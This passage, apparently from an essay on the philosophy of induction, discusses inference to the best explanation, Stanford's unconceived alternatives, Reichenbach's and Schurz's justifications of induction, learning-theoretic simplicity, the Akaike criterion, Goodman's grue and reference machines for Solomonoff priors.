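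Davey's first change is to require a justified belief that H is the best of all the *easily available* explanations, including any that the agent hasn't thought of. The angry agent doesn't meet this requirement.

It isn't always enough, however. Suppose an agent who knows very little about a forest's wildlife searches it for Bigfoot by day and night, in summer and winter, and with hidden cameras, but finds nothing. The best available explanation is that Bigfoot doesn't live there. But the forest keeps producing surprises, and for all the agent knows, it may shelter animals that are extraordinarily good at avoiding people. The experts don't know enough yet, even though nobody has been careless.

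Davey therefore adds a second condition. An agent is justified in believing H if it is justified in believing both that

- H is the best of all easily available explanations, and
- H would remain the best of them if scientific inquiry freely continued.

The second condition covers explanations that nobody has thought of yet. Davey argues that we can have justified beliefs about these, drawing on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Such a test can eliminate a whole class of rivals at once. In Mayo's example, a detective can rule out a killer over six feet tall without examining every tall person. Jean Perrin did something similar for Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. He argued that any cause outside the liquid would make the particles move in a coordinated way, and he found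 no coordination in his experiments.

This answer is better than Lipton's because its reasoning also applies to hypotheses no one has formulated. It still relies on background beliefs, which in Perrin's case are about what any outside cause would have to do. It also does not rule out any hypothesis outside the class it eliminates. No run of zeros, for example, can be a severe test of "always zeros" against every source that switches later.

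Davey admits that "easily available" is vague and depends on context, and his examples suggest that different kinds of fact can make an explanation available. The hypothesis about β is available because the agent would think of it when calm, which is a fact about the agent. But Davey also counts an explanation as available if it is in a textbook at hand or if a physicist friend nearby could supply it, and those are facts about the agent's community. General relativity wasn't easily available to the ancient Greeks, although it described their world as well as it does ours, so the truth of an explanation doesn't make it available. The state of the world matters mainly to the second condition, because it affects what further inquiry would find.

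The standard is thus objective in one respect, since an agent can't meet it just by failing to think of rival hypotheses. But it varies with time and place, so two people with the same observations can be entitled to believe different things if one has better-informed neighbours.

The second condition also has an odd consequence. Davey specifies *free* inquiry so that a dictator who bans research can't make existing theories more believable, but his account allows natural obstacles to have that effect. If an asteroid destroys the forest, nobody can search it any further, and Davey is content to accept that it then becomes easier to be justified in believing that Bigfoot never lived there. It is hard to see why, since the asteroid has destroyed evidence without providing any.

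Davey leaves open a more general worry, that evidence strong enough to show that H will stay ahead of all future rivals may already justify believing H directly. IBE would then be safe from bad lots, but it would also be unnecessary. The Perrin case suggests that this worry is serious, since the experiment supports his conclusion whether or not anyone asks which explanation is best.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

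Van Fraassen argued that agents need a reason to think the set of hypotheses they are considering includes the truth. The philosopher Kyle Stanford went further in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), arguing that in fundamental science the historical record is a reason to think it doesn't.

John Stuart Mill raised this worry in the nineteenth century. He wrote that besides two theories that fit the known facts, there are probably "a thousand more" that our minds are unfitted to conceive. The French physicist Pierre Duhem later discussed experiments that were supposed to prove that light is a wave by refuting the theory that it is a stream of particles. He asked whether light had to be either one. Physicists now describe light with quantum theory, which fits neither of those theories.

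Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, and *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) summarises it. Charles Darwin thought that the features of a parent's body directly cause the matching features of its offspring, and did not consider that the same hereditary material might produce both. Francis Galton assumed that each unit of hereditary material takes effect automatically and that the material itself grows into the organs. He missed the possibilities that a unit's effect depends on other units and that the material encodes organs without turning into them. August Weismann did not conceive of a way for each specialised cell to keep a full copy of the hereditary information. Later biologists accepted all of the ideas that these three had missed.

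In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination, Kyle Stanford stresses that earlier scientists failed to think of later theories, rather than ignoring or dismissing them, even though the evidence they had would have supported those theories well. He finds the same pattern in mechanics, from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to contemporary theories. Because scientists have repeatedly missed well-supported alternatives, he infers that they are probably missing some now. He calls this inference the New Induction.

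This argument is meant to answer philosophers who refuse to doubt a theory until somebody produces a serious rival, because at each of these earlier stages nobody could have produced one. It is narrower than general scepticism, since Stanford's target is inference by elimination, in which scientists refute all the rivals they know of and accept the survivor. He accepts such inferences where people can be reasonably sure of listing the likely explanations, as they usually can when wondering who left a mess in the kitchen. He also concedes that history provides only fallible evidence.

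### What the history supports

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that Stanford's detailed evidence concerns three individuals over about 25 years, and that other scientists soon thought of what these three had missed. A community can think of a theory that most of its members would miss. If each scientist has only a 1% chance of thinking of a particular missing theory, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of 500 scientists working independently will think of it.

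That calculation assumes that the scientists work independently. According to *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022), Stanford later replied that modern scientific institutions have become more conservative and now give researchers less freedom to develop alternatives. If everyone has the same training and needs the approval of the same reviewers, 500 scientists may be little better than five at finding alternatives. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the danger of unconceived rivals depends on factors such as how a scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around. This seems more sensible than a single verdict on all of fundamental science.

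Stanford also replies that the range of serious possibilities may have no limit, so no community could ever exhaust it. Ruhmkorff answers that the history doesn't show this. People may be bad at thinking of serious possibilities, but it doesn't follow that there is always another one to find.

The historical sample is also biased, he argues, because it consists of theories that scientists have since replaced. Suppose a field has only three plausible theories, and scientists think of them one at a time, ending with the true one, which they now accept. A historian will find that scientists replaced each abandoned theory with one that nobody had thought of when they accepted the old one. The historian would find the same pattern if scientists had yet to think of another three hundred plausible theories, but the current theory would then probably be false.

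This is a strong objection to Stanford's argument, but it doesn't rebut van Fraassen's. Ruhmkorff agrees that scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, still need to give some reason to think that plausible unconceived rivals are unlikely to exist.

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* raises a different difficulty. Scientists need to think of only the relevant alternatives, but it is unclear what makes an alternative relevant. If it must be probable given how the world is, then phlogiston was never relevant, and neither were most of the other theories on Stanford's list. By that standard, the only relevant theory that past scientists missed in each field is the one we accept today. The same follows if present-day scientists judge relevance.

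The remaining option is to ask what past scientists themselves would have found plausible, which requires guessing how they would have reacted to theories they never saw. Eighteenth-century physicists had none of the evidence that led to quantum theory, and might well have dismissed a quantum account of light as absurd.

The difficulty affects some of Stanford's cases more than others. The idea that one hereditary material shapes both parent and child doesn't depend on exotic physics, and Darwin would probably have taken it seriously. The bad lot objection is also little weakened if only one theory was missing from each list, as long as that theory was the true one.

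Frost-Arnold's *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* discusses cases in which scientists considered the later theory and rejected it. Ptolemy considered whether the Earth rotates and argued that it does not. In the eighteenth century, many researchers knew of the idea that heat is the motion of a body's parts, but preferred to treat heat as a substance, partly because it can cross a vacuum. Daniel Bernoulli published something very close to the modern kinetic theory of gases in 1738, about a century before it became widely accepted. A longer list of hypotheses would not have helped these scientists, because the idea was already available to them. They ranked the hypotheses wrongly, or at least the evidence behind their ranking was misleading.

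Frost-Arnold also points out that extrapolation has failed in much the same way. Before 1911, physicists assumed that the electrical resistance of metals would keep falling smoothly as they got colder. Then Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that the resistance of mercury abruptly vanishes near absolute zero. The physicists had extended a pattern, as an agent does when it expects another zero, rather than working through a list of rival hypotheses, and they hadn't realised that very low temperatures might be different. Stanford wants to restrict his doubts to inference by elimination, but it is hard to see why failures of imagination shouldn't matter for extrapolation too.

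In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi applies Stanford's argument to philosophy. Philosophers have regularly failed to foresee serious objections to their theories. Behaviourists, for example, did not anticipate Noam Chomsky's argument that reinforcement can't explain how children learn language. If Stanford's induction is good, then by the same reasoning today's philosophical theories probably face serious objections that nobody has thought of, and people shouldn't believe those theories either. That includes antirealism, here the view that we should not believe our scientific theories to be even approximately true. If antirealists call their view a scientific theory instead, Stanford's own induction applies to it. Realists avoid this problem, Mizrahi says, because they never accepted Stanford's induction.

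The parallel should make anyone who relies on the New Induction less confident. But someone who gives up antirealism for this reason doesn't gain a reason to believe any scientific theory. They would have to suspend judgement about both antirealism and the theories.

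## The view that a method can be justified without a guarantee that its choice is true

Someone who suspends judgement about every theory still has to make predictions, and needs a method for making them. Some philosophers have tried to justify a method by arguing that it serves a certain goal at least as well as any alternative, without claiming that the hypotheses it selects are true, or even probable.

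### Reichenbach's argument

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the best-known early attempt to justify a method this way in the 1930s. He accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can prove induction will succeed. But he thought he could show that induction will succeed if any method can, so anyone who wants to predict the future has nothing to lose by using it.

Reichenbach believed that all inductive inference reduces to estimating long-run frequencies. His "straight rule" uses the frequency observed so far as the estimate, so if 30 of the first 40 digits in a sequence are zeros, it estimates 75%. If the frequency of zeros approaches a limit as the sequence continues, so do the rule's estimates, because they are the observed frequencies. If the frequency has no limit, no method can find one.

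Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, describes several gaps in this argument. One is that infinitely many other rules also approach any limit that exists. For example, an agent could keep its estimate at 0% for the first million digits and then use the straight rule. Reichenbach's argument therefore gives no reason to expect another zero after the first ten.

Some methods can also succeed when the frequency has no limit. Suppose a source prints one zero, two ones, four zeros, eight ones and so on, doubling the run each time. The frequency of zeros swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every digit. A clairvoyant could do the same for a source with no pattern.

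Reichenbach replied that the straight rule would detect the clairvoyant's success, since it would estimate a high frequency of correct predictions. But he never worked out how a single rule could follow both the digits and the people predicting them. Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, reports that the arguments failed to persuade most other philosophers.

### Reaching the truth in the long run

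Hilary Putnam, a student of Reichenbach's, extended the idea beyond frequencies in the 1960s. His work and that of the computer scientist E. Mark Gold led to formal learning theory, which studies methods that are certain to settle on the right answer eventually, whatever the observations are. Learning theorists call these methods reliable.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist says yes after the first black raven and gives up that answer only if a raven of another colour turns up. A sceptical one never goes beyond the evidence. If all ravens are black, the bold ornithologist is right from the start, while the sceptic never answers the question. Only the bold method is reliable, although the bold ornithologist can never be certain of having reached the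 truth.

But sticking with a hypothesis until the evidence refutes it doesn't always work. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No number of observed swans refutes either hypothesis, so someone who starts with the wrong one can dismiss counterexamples as exceptions forever. A reliable method here is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour.

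Reliability still permits any behaviour in the short run. Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's approach needed extra principles of rationality to fix this. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, adds more goals instead. One is to reach the truth as soon as possible, meaning that no other reliable method would reach it at least as soon in every case and sooner in some. Another is to change one's mind as few times as possible in the worst case.

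### Green, grue and changes of mind

Schulte applies these goals to Goodman's riddle. He assumes that either all emeralds are green or all are grue, and he allows any date for the change from green to blue. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, the hypotheses are "always zeros" and "n zeros, then ones" for every n.

Suppose one agent adopts "always zeros" from the start, and another adopts "ten zeros, then ones" once it has seen ten zeros. If the zeros continue, the second agent must eventually switch to "always zeros", or it will never find the truth about a source that prints only zeros. Suppose it switches as soon as it sees an eleventh zero.

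| What the source prints after ten zeros | Changes of mind by the agent that adopts "always zeros" | Changes of mind by the agent that adopts "ten zeros, then ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros forever | 0 | 1 |
| Ones from the eleventh digit | 1 | 0 |
| More zeros, then ones | 1 | 2 |

In the worst case, the first agent changes its mind once and the second changes its mind twice. Waiting longer before adopting "always zeros" wouldn't help the second agent, because a one could still appear afterwards. Schulte and the American philosopher Kevin Kelly proved that, for this hypothesis set, expecting green is the only reliable policy that meets both added goals. If speed doesn't matter, an agent may withhold its opinion for a while, but it still may not adopt a grue hypothesis as long as every emerald observed has been green.

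This argument doesn't depend on the description language, because it relies only on which observations rule out which hypotheses, and translation doesn't change that. People who spoke of zerones and oneros would count the same changes of mind. This is an advantage over counting adjustable details or measuring program length.

The argument depends on the hypothesis set. Suppose that "always zeros" and "ten zeros, then ones" are the only hypotheses. The eleventh digit will decide between them, so an agent that waits for it never has to change its mind. An agent that wants an answer sooner has to guess, and either guess may force it to change its mind once. The theory does not favour "always zeros" over "ten zeros, then ones" in this case. Schulte says that an agent whose goals conflict in this way must strike "a subjective balance" between them.

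With other hypothesis sets, the same reasoning favours grue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges. To construct such a set for the digits, suppose an agent is sure that the source prints ten zeros, then some number of ones, possibly none or infinitely many, and then only zeros. This set includes "always zeros", the case with no ones. A zero at any point after the tenth digit would settle the question, but no number of ones would. An agent that adopts "ten zeros, then ones forever" changes its mind at most once, whereas one that adopts "always zeros" may have to abandon it at the eleventh digit, adopt "ten zeros, then ones forever", and abandon that too when the zeros return.

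Hardly anyone would take this set seriously for an unfamiliar source, but the reason for dismissing it has to come from outside the theory. A very broad set doesn't solve the problem either. If the source may switch any finite number of times, every reliable method may have to change its answer any number of times, so comparing worst cases no longer favours any method.

### Kelly's defence of simplicity

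Kelly developed this reasoning into a general defence of Occam's razor. He argues that starting with the simplest hypothesis is the most direct way to the truth, wherever the truth lies, just as a straight highway takes a motorist to a town with fewer turns than winding back roads. His argument doesn't assume that the world is simple. He thinks a fixed bias towards simple hypotheses would be like a stopped watch, which is sometimes right but can't be used to tell the time.

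To state this precisely, learning theorists need a definition of simplicity. One procedure gives each hypothesis a rank:

1. Find every hypothesis that a finite number of observations could establish by ruling out all the others. These have rank 0.
2. Remove them, and find every hypothesis that observations could establish if only the remaining ones were possible. These have rank 1.
3. Continue in the same way, raising the rank by one each time, until there is nothing more to remove.

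Hypotheses with higher ranks count as simpler. In Schulte's version of the riddle, "ten zeros, then ones" has rank 0, because ten zeros followed by a one would establish it. "Always zeros" remains after the first step, so it has rank 1.

Suppose physicists know that at most three undiscovered kinds of particle exist, and that they will eventually detect every kind that does. Finding three would establish that there are three, so the hypothesis "three" has rank 0, "two" has rank 1, "one" has rank 2 and "none" has rank 3. A physicist who believes only in the kinds already detected will change their mind at most three times. A physicist who starts by assuming that there is one undetected kind may have to give that up after years of failed searches. If three kinds are then discovered, they will change their mind again at each discovery, for a total of four changes.

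The theorem covers any hypothesis set that the procedure eventually empties. A method minimizes the worst-case number of changes if and only if it meets two conditions. It adopts a hypothesis only when that hypothesis alone has the highest rank among those that fit the evidence, and it gives up a hypothesis only when the evidence refutes it. If two hypotheses tie for simplest, the agent has to wait.

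This ranking doesn't always match the everyday idea of simplicity. Physicists use conservation laws to explain why certain reactions between particles never occur. A theory with more independent laws ranks higher because it rules out more reactions. According to the encyclopedia entry, a method that always rules out as many unobserved reactions as possible arrives at laws that agree exactly with the Standard Model's, including the conservation of electric charge. A version that may also posit unseen particles rediscovers the electron antineutrino. These results show that the method can produce good science, although physicists had already found the answers by other means.

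The verdict also depends on which changes of mind matter. Konstantin Genin and Kelly count only the regressive ones, in which an agent abandons a true hypothesis for a false one. This seems a better measure of failure, but it is less help against grue. If all emeralds are green, an agent that keeps expecting the change to blue at the next emerald only replaces one false hypothesis with another. The result is different if the question is only whether a blue emerald will ever appear. An agent that answers yes while every emerald so far is green may have to switch to no after a long wait, and then back to yes when a blue one appears, in which case it abandoned a true answer when it switched to no.

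Once the question, the hypothesis set and the goals are fixed, every agent gets the same recommendation. The encyclopedia entry compares such recommendations to what Immanuel Kant called hypothetical imperatives, which are instructions for people who have a certain aim. But an agent may not share the aim of doing well in the worst case. Agent 2, who gives "ten zeros, then ones" a probability of about 89%, expects to change its mind less often if it adopts that hypothesis. Schulte prefers worst cases because they don't depend on personal probabilities. That is a fair reason, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the worst case is too improbable to worry about.

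The theorem also gives no reason to believe the simplest hypothesis. After ten zeros, an agent might give "always zeros" a probability of 1% and spread the other 99% over infinitely many later switching points. The agent would minimise its worst-case number of changes of mind by adopting "always zeros", even though it is almost certain that the hypothesis is false. Kelly's argument is still a good reason to use the simplest hypothesis as a working hypothesis.

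### Learning from the record of other methods

Schurz returned to Reichenbach's idea about the clairvoyant in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008). He proposed what he calls meta-induction, which applies induction to prediction methods instead of directly to events. The agent tracks how well each available method has done and gives more weight to the successful ones. If a clairvoyant keeps being right, the agent ends up following the clairvoyant.

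Simply copying the most successful method can go badly wrong. Suppose one method always predicts a zero, another always predicts a one, and the agent has to name a digit each time. A hostile source could always print the digit the agent didn't name. The agent would then be wrong every time, even though one of the two methods would be right at least half the time.

The remedy is to hedge. The agent predicts a probability, which is a weighted average of the methods' predictions. Suppose there are k methods, and each prediction has a loss between 0 for a perfect one and 1 for the worst possible. The loss could be the distance between the predicted probability of a one and the digit that appears. If Lᵢ is the total loss of method i so far, exponential weighting gives it a weight proportional to

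e^(−η × Lᵢ)

where the learning rate η controls how strongly the agent responds to differences in success.

Let A be the agent's total loss after n rounds, and B the total loss of the best method. If averaging predictions never produces a greater loss than the average of the separate losses, then

e^(−ηB) ≤ Σ e^(−ηLᵢ) ≤ k × e^(−ηA + η²n/8)

The left-hand inequality holds because the sum includes the best method's own term. For the other, the sum starts at k, and each round multiplies it by at most e^(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the agent's loss in that round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

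A − B ≤ (ln k)/η + ηn/8

An agent that knows the number of rounds in advance can make the right-hand side as small as possible by setting η to √(8 ln k / n). Dividing by n then shows that the agent's average loss exceeds that of the best method by at most

√((ln k) / (2n))

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.034. The learning rate is then about 0.136, so a method whose total loss is 50 lower than another's has almost 900 times its weight. If the agent doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it can lower the learning rate as it goes, which weakens the bound only somewhat.

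The formula is the same as the one for choosing the rule with the fewest errors, but this result holds for any source, even one trying to deceive the agent, while the earlier result required independent draws from an unchanging source. With logarithmic loss and a learning rate of 1, exponential weighting becomes ordinary Bayesian updating, and the log-loss guarantee for mixtures applies.

Schurz's guarantee doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because it limits only how far the agent can fall behind the best available method. If all the methods do badly, the agent may do badly too. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that the theorems don't apply only when all situations are weighted equally. Loosely speaking, one method generalises better than another on as many priors as it does worse.

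### From successful methods to science

Meta-induction alone doesn't support ordinary induction, since astrology might have had the better record. Schurz adds that scientific methods have in fact predicted much more successfully than their rivals. An agent that follows meta-induction should therefore favour science at present. He argues that this avoids Hume's circle, because the mathematical guarantee for meta-induction holds whether or not the future resembles the past.

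The argument doesn't help an agent choose between hypotheses whose predictions have agreed so far. Over the first ten zeros, a method based on "always zeros" and one based on "ten zeros, then ones" make identical predictions and therefore have identical losses. If they are the only two methods and start with equal weights, the agent gives the eleventh digit an even chance of being a zero. Schurz originally set Goodman's riddle aside by assuming that the events are described in suitable terms, which Sterkenburg calls a weak response. Sterkenburg suggests treating the whole of scientific method, whatever it consists of, as a single competitor. This is enough to compare science with horoscopes, but not to choose between two scientific hypotheses.

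Leah Henderson has objected that the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction relies on an approximation condition that doesn't hold. Recommending a weighted average doesn't automatically mean recommending the method with the largest weight, because the two can give quite different predictions. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, accepts that the condition she describes is too strong but replies that a weaker one is enough.

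The guarantee is also limited to methods whose predictions the agent can obtain. An agent with ten poor methods may do no better than the best of them, much as someone using IBE may infer the best of a bad lot. Schurz replies that a method nobody can consult is irrelevant to what an agent should do. He adds that it is always sensible to look for better methods, and that meta-induction can include them when they are found. This is a good answer if the agent only has to choose which method to use, but it would not give van Fraassen the reason to believe that he was asking for.

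New methods do create a technical problem. Sterkenburg argued that the justification needs a guarantee for a growing pool of methods, while the original theorem assumed a fixed one. In *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), Schurz extended the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The speed of growth matters because, if the number of methods doubled every round, ln k in the formula would grow as fast as n, and the bound would stay at about 0.59 however long the agent continued. Always predicting 50% would do better than that, with an average loss of 0.5.

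One could also try to include every possible method from the start. Sterkenburg notes that a universal mixture of all computable predictors resembles Reichenbach's idea, since it would succeed whenever any algorithm does. But Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no algorithm can succeed in every such case.

Schurz's theorem is objective in a strong sense, because it holds for every agent and every sequence of events. Its recommendations still depend on the available methods, their records and how the agent measures loss. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument can justify following science only "for now", because a change in science's record could shift the weights to another method. The original argument justifies relying on tomorrow's weather forecast, but not believing the theory behind it. Schurz has since tried to extend the argument to general laws.

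### Simplicity for the sake of prediction

The Akaike criterion (AIC) is also meant to predict well. It scores a model by its best log-likelihood minus its number of adjustable parameters. Forster and Sober brought it to philosophers' attention in 1994 as a case where statisticians could say exactly how much weight to give simplicity.

The penalty corrects for overfitting, the adjustment of a model to accidents of the data. Suppose that a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses. Estimating the chance of heads as 55% fits those tosses slightly better than assuming a fair coin, with a log-likelihood of −68.8 against −69.3. But if the next 100 tosses produce 42 heads, the 55% estimate fits them worse, with a log-likelihood of −71.4 against an unchanged −69.3 for the fair coin.

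Akaike calculated the average size of this effect. With plenty of data, adjusting one parameter to fit the data raises the log-likelihood of those data by about one half, compared with using the parameter's true value, and lowers the log-likelihood of new data from the same source by about one half. The original fit therefore overstates the model's predictive accuracy by about 1 for each parameter, which is why the penalty equals the number of parameters.

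Norton applies the criterion to two models of 100 coin tosses. The first has no adjustable parameters because the chance of heads is fixed at one half. The second has one adjustable parameter, the chance of heads, which can take any value.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Score of the fair coin | Log-likelihood of the adjustable model | Score of the adjustable model | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
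| 55 | −69.31 | −68.81 | −69.81 | Fair coin |
| 57 | −69.31 | −68.33 | −69.33 | Fair coin |
| 58 | −69.31 | −68.03 | −69.03 | Adjustable |
| 60 | −69.31 | −67.30 | −68.30 | Adjustable |

The criterion selects the fair-coin model for any result from 43 to 57 heads. The calculation assumes plenty of data, a model that contains the truth, independent tosses, and a constant chance of heads. Given these assumptions and the same list of models, everyone gets the same answer.

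Critics have argued that grue-like redescriptions undermine the criterion. Forster replied that changing the vocabulary doesn't change the number of adjustable parameters. This seems right, but someone still has to decide which models to compare. Norton points out that an agent can fit a parameter to the data, declare that value fixed and present the result as a new model. The new model fits just as well with one fewer parameter, so it scores one point higher. An agent could get "ten zeros, then ones" this way by starting with "n zeros, then ones" and fixing n after counting the zeros. The formula doesn't correct for this because it doesn't include where the models came from.

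Forster and Sober present predictive accuracy as the goal of the criterion. Norton thinks this understates its purpose, since false theories can also predict well. Archaeologists who map bone fragments may want to know whether the bones came from one source or two, even if there are no more fragments to predict. He argues that the criterion is really designed to find the truth, because its derivation assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses.

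But with limited data, the goals of truth and accuracy can conflict. Suppose that the true chance of heads is 52%. Compared with using the true chance, assuming a fair coin lowers the expected log-likelihood of 100 new tosses by only about 0.08, while estimating the chance from 100 earlier tosses lowers it by about 0.5. An agent that only wants to predict the tosses does better on average by assuming the coin is fair, even though that assumption is false.

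## Whether one description language is better than the others

Most measures of simplicity change when the vocabulary changes, although the number of adjustable parameters in a model does not. This would matter less if one language were the right one for stating hypotheses, because every agent could then measure simplicity in that language. Philosophers have looked for it among ordinary predicates such as "green", and computer scientists among universal machines.

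### Goodman's symmetry

The usual objection to "grue", that its definition mentions a date, fails because of a symmetry Goodman pointed out. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before the chosen date, or if it is green and nobody examines it before then. "Green" and "blue" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen" in exactly the same way, and those definitions also mention the date.

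| Word | Means this for things examined before the date | Means this for all other things |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | Green | Blue |
| Bleen | Blue | Green |
| Green | Grue | Bleen |
| Blue | Bleen | Grue |

For a speaker who learned "grue" and "bleen" first, "all emeralds are grue" is a plain generalisation, while "all emeralds are green" has to be expressed as "emeralds examined before the date are grue and the rest are bleen". Choosing the shorter statement would therefore lead this speaker to conclude that all emeralds are grue, and a speaker who learned "green" and "blue" first to conclude that all emeralds are green.

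Richard Swinburne answered that we can tell whether a thing is green just by looking, whereas we also need to know the date to tell whether it is grue. When the two predicates lead to different predictions, he would base the prediction on the one that needs no date. This difference is real for people, but it may only reflect how human eyes work. A creature whose eyes responded to grueness would need to know the date to tell whether something was green. We and the creature could each object that the other's eyes must contain a clock.

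To stay consistent, the grue speaker has to redefine many other terms. Green light has a characteristic range of wavelengths, so "wavelength" needs a date-dependent counterpart too, and so do the terms for the instruments that measure it. If the redefinitions extend to all of physics, the two languages may just be two notations for the same facts. If some terms are left unchanged, then something in the world distinguishes green from grue. But an agent can use that fact only if it knows about it, and all its evidence comes from before the date.

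Rudolf Carnap suggested extending from observed cases to new ones only those properties that we can express without naming a particular object or time. But he assumed a language whose basic predicates already stand for simple properties, and Goodman was asking how anyone could know which properties are simple.

### Past usage and natural properties

Goodman's own answer was that we should make predictions using words that people have a history of using in predictions. He called this history "entrenchment". Anyone can check the record of past predictions to see that "green" is well entrenched and "grue" is not.

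But the success of those predictions doesn't favour "green" over "grue", since before the date "grue" would have produced equally good ones. The only remaining difference is that people happened to use "green". A community that had used "grue" instead would be just as entitled to expect blue emeralds. Entrenchment can therefore produce agreement among people who share a language, but it gives them no reason to think their predictions will come true.

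Quine traced our preference for "green" over "grue" to a sense of similarity more basic than language. Two green emeralds seem more alike to us than a green one and a blue one that both count as grue. He thought people and other animals are born with this sense, and that natural selection may have shaped it because creatures that sorted things in useful ways made better predictions. This plausibly explains where our preference comes from, but ancestors who expected grue things to stay grue would have survived just as well if the date in the definition of "grue" was still to come. The account also doesn't explain how people revise their sense of similarity, as biologists did when they stopped classing whales with fish.

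The American philosopher David Lewis held that the difference between better and worse description languages lies in the world itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* illustrates his view with pairs of properties, such as "being electrically charged" and "being electrically charged and not part of a fish". The first is more natural, and on Lewis's view it would be even if intelligent life had never existed. He held that some properties are perfectly natural, and he expected physics to play the main part in finding them. Other properties are less natural the longer and more complex their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

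If Lewis is right, the best description language is the one whose basic words stand for the perfectly natural properties. Theodore Sider objects that many familiar properties, perhaps including both green and grue, have only infinitely long definitions in that language, so measuring naturalness by length of definition would make them all equally natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still widely accept length of definition as a rough guide to naturalness, while some reject the idea of naturalness as a projection of human purposes onto the world.

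Which properties are fundamental is also a separate question from which properties it is reasonable to use in predictions. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* uses separate names for the properties that play the metaphysical roles and those that are rational to extend to new cases. Lewis needs the two to match. Even if they do, physicists discover fundamental properties by choosing among theories that fit their data, so they need a way to compare theories before they know which language is best. An agent that has seen ten zeros and knows nothing else can't use Lewis's language.

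### Swapping two programs

Goodman's symmetry also applies to program length. The invariance theorem allows another machine to swap the lengths of "always zeros" (8 bits) and "ten zeros, then ones" (14 bits), as long as the interpreters take at least 6 bits. If U is the original machine, we can build such a machine, V, by flipping every digit of U's output after the tenth. Every program that prints only zeros on U prints ten zeros and then ones on V, and vice versa, so the two hypotheses swap lengths. The fair coin still takes 5 bits, because flipping random digits produces random digits.

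| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "always zeros" | 8 bits | 14 bits |
| Length of "ten zeros, then ones" | 14 bits | 8 bits |
| Length of the fair coin | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Prior odds of "always zeros" against "ten zeros, then ones" | 64 to 1 | 1 to 64 |
| Probability of another zero after ten zeros | 98% | 2% |

V corresponds to a speaker who grew up with "zerone" and "onero". V isn't more complicated than U just because we built it by adding a device to U. Suppose that a certain prefix, serving as an interpreter, makes U flip the digits after the tenth in whatever the rest of the program prints. U then behaves like V. On V, the attached device flips those digits back, so the same prefix makes V behave like U. Someone who started with V could equally well describe U as V with a flipping device attached.

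Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a more extreme example. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for a string of a million random bits. A second machine could print that string if its program is 0, and run the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if the program starts with 1. The second machine is still universal, but it gives the string a probability of at least one half, compared with about 1 in 2^1,000,000 on the ordinary machine.

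### What would make a machine natural

Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude such machines as unnatural. They suggest that everyone first agree on one reference machine, then count another machine as natural if a short program on the agreed machine can interpret it. Müller's rigged machine fails this test because its interpreter would have to contain the million random bits.

The difficulty is choosing the first machine. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that looking for the most natural one would be circular, but they think the exact choice matters little because natural machines differ only by small constants. Yet even a 6-bit constant reversed the odds after ten zeros.

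Another proposal is to use assembly language, a processor's own instructions, as a fairly unbiased standard. A programmer could invent a language in which one command prints a long string, but the string would reappear when the program was translated into assembly. Translation therefore exposes large tricks like this one. It doesn't show that assembly is unbiased when differences are small, and assembly may not be, because engineers designed processors for tasks that people find useful.

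Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest supplying the agent's prior knowledge as data. The agent can give it to the machine as extra input, much like the second tape that Ebtekar and colleagues use, or put it before the observations, as if it were earlier data. With all of science before the ten zeros, the sequence is very long, so Rathmanner and Hutter expect the choice of machine to make little difference to most predictions.

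This seems to be their most useful proposal, since records of many other sources are good evidence about how often sources switch. But the records end at the tenth zero, and a machine could flip every digit after that. Specifying any position in the first trillion digits takes only about 40 bits, so the interpreter for such a machine could still be fairly short. Excluding such a machine would again require a definition of "natural".

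### Ranking machines by how easily others imitate them

Müller tried to derive that definition of a natural machine from how easily machines can imitate each other. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one by adding a single bit to a program, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps natural machines are the ones that others can imitate with few added bits.

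To make this precise, he imagines a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads random bits one at a time. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input just as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that machine. The walk avoids bits that lead to machines that aren't universal. If it spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, wherever it started, these shares would form a stationary distribution. We could use them as weights to average the Solomonoff prior over all the machines. Commenters on the forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* discuss a similar idea and wonder whether such a distribution exists.

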